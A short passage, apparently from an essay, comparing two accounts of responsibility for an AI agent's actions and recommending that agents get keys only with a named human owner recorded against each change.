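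Somebody also has to be responsible for what an agent does. Burgess makes each part responsible for what it accepts: the model for responding to prompts, the agent for acting on the model's replies, and the tools for allowing access. But he also gives the agent "ultimate" responsibility for shielding users from harm, its owner ultimate responsibility for the agent, and the user final responsibility for relying on the service. A customer whose card number has leaked still can't tell whom to sue. Liu's account is clearer because every chain of responsibility ends with a person. The maintainer can apply this by issuing keys only to agents with a named owner and recording that name with every change. If card numbers leak, the maintainer will know whom to call, though a court may still have to decide how much each company should pay.
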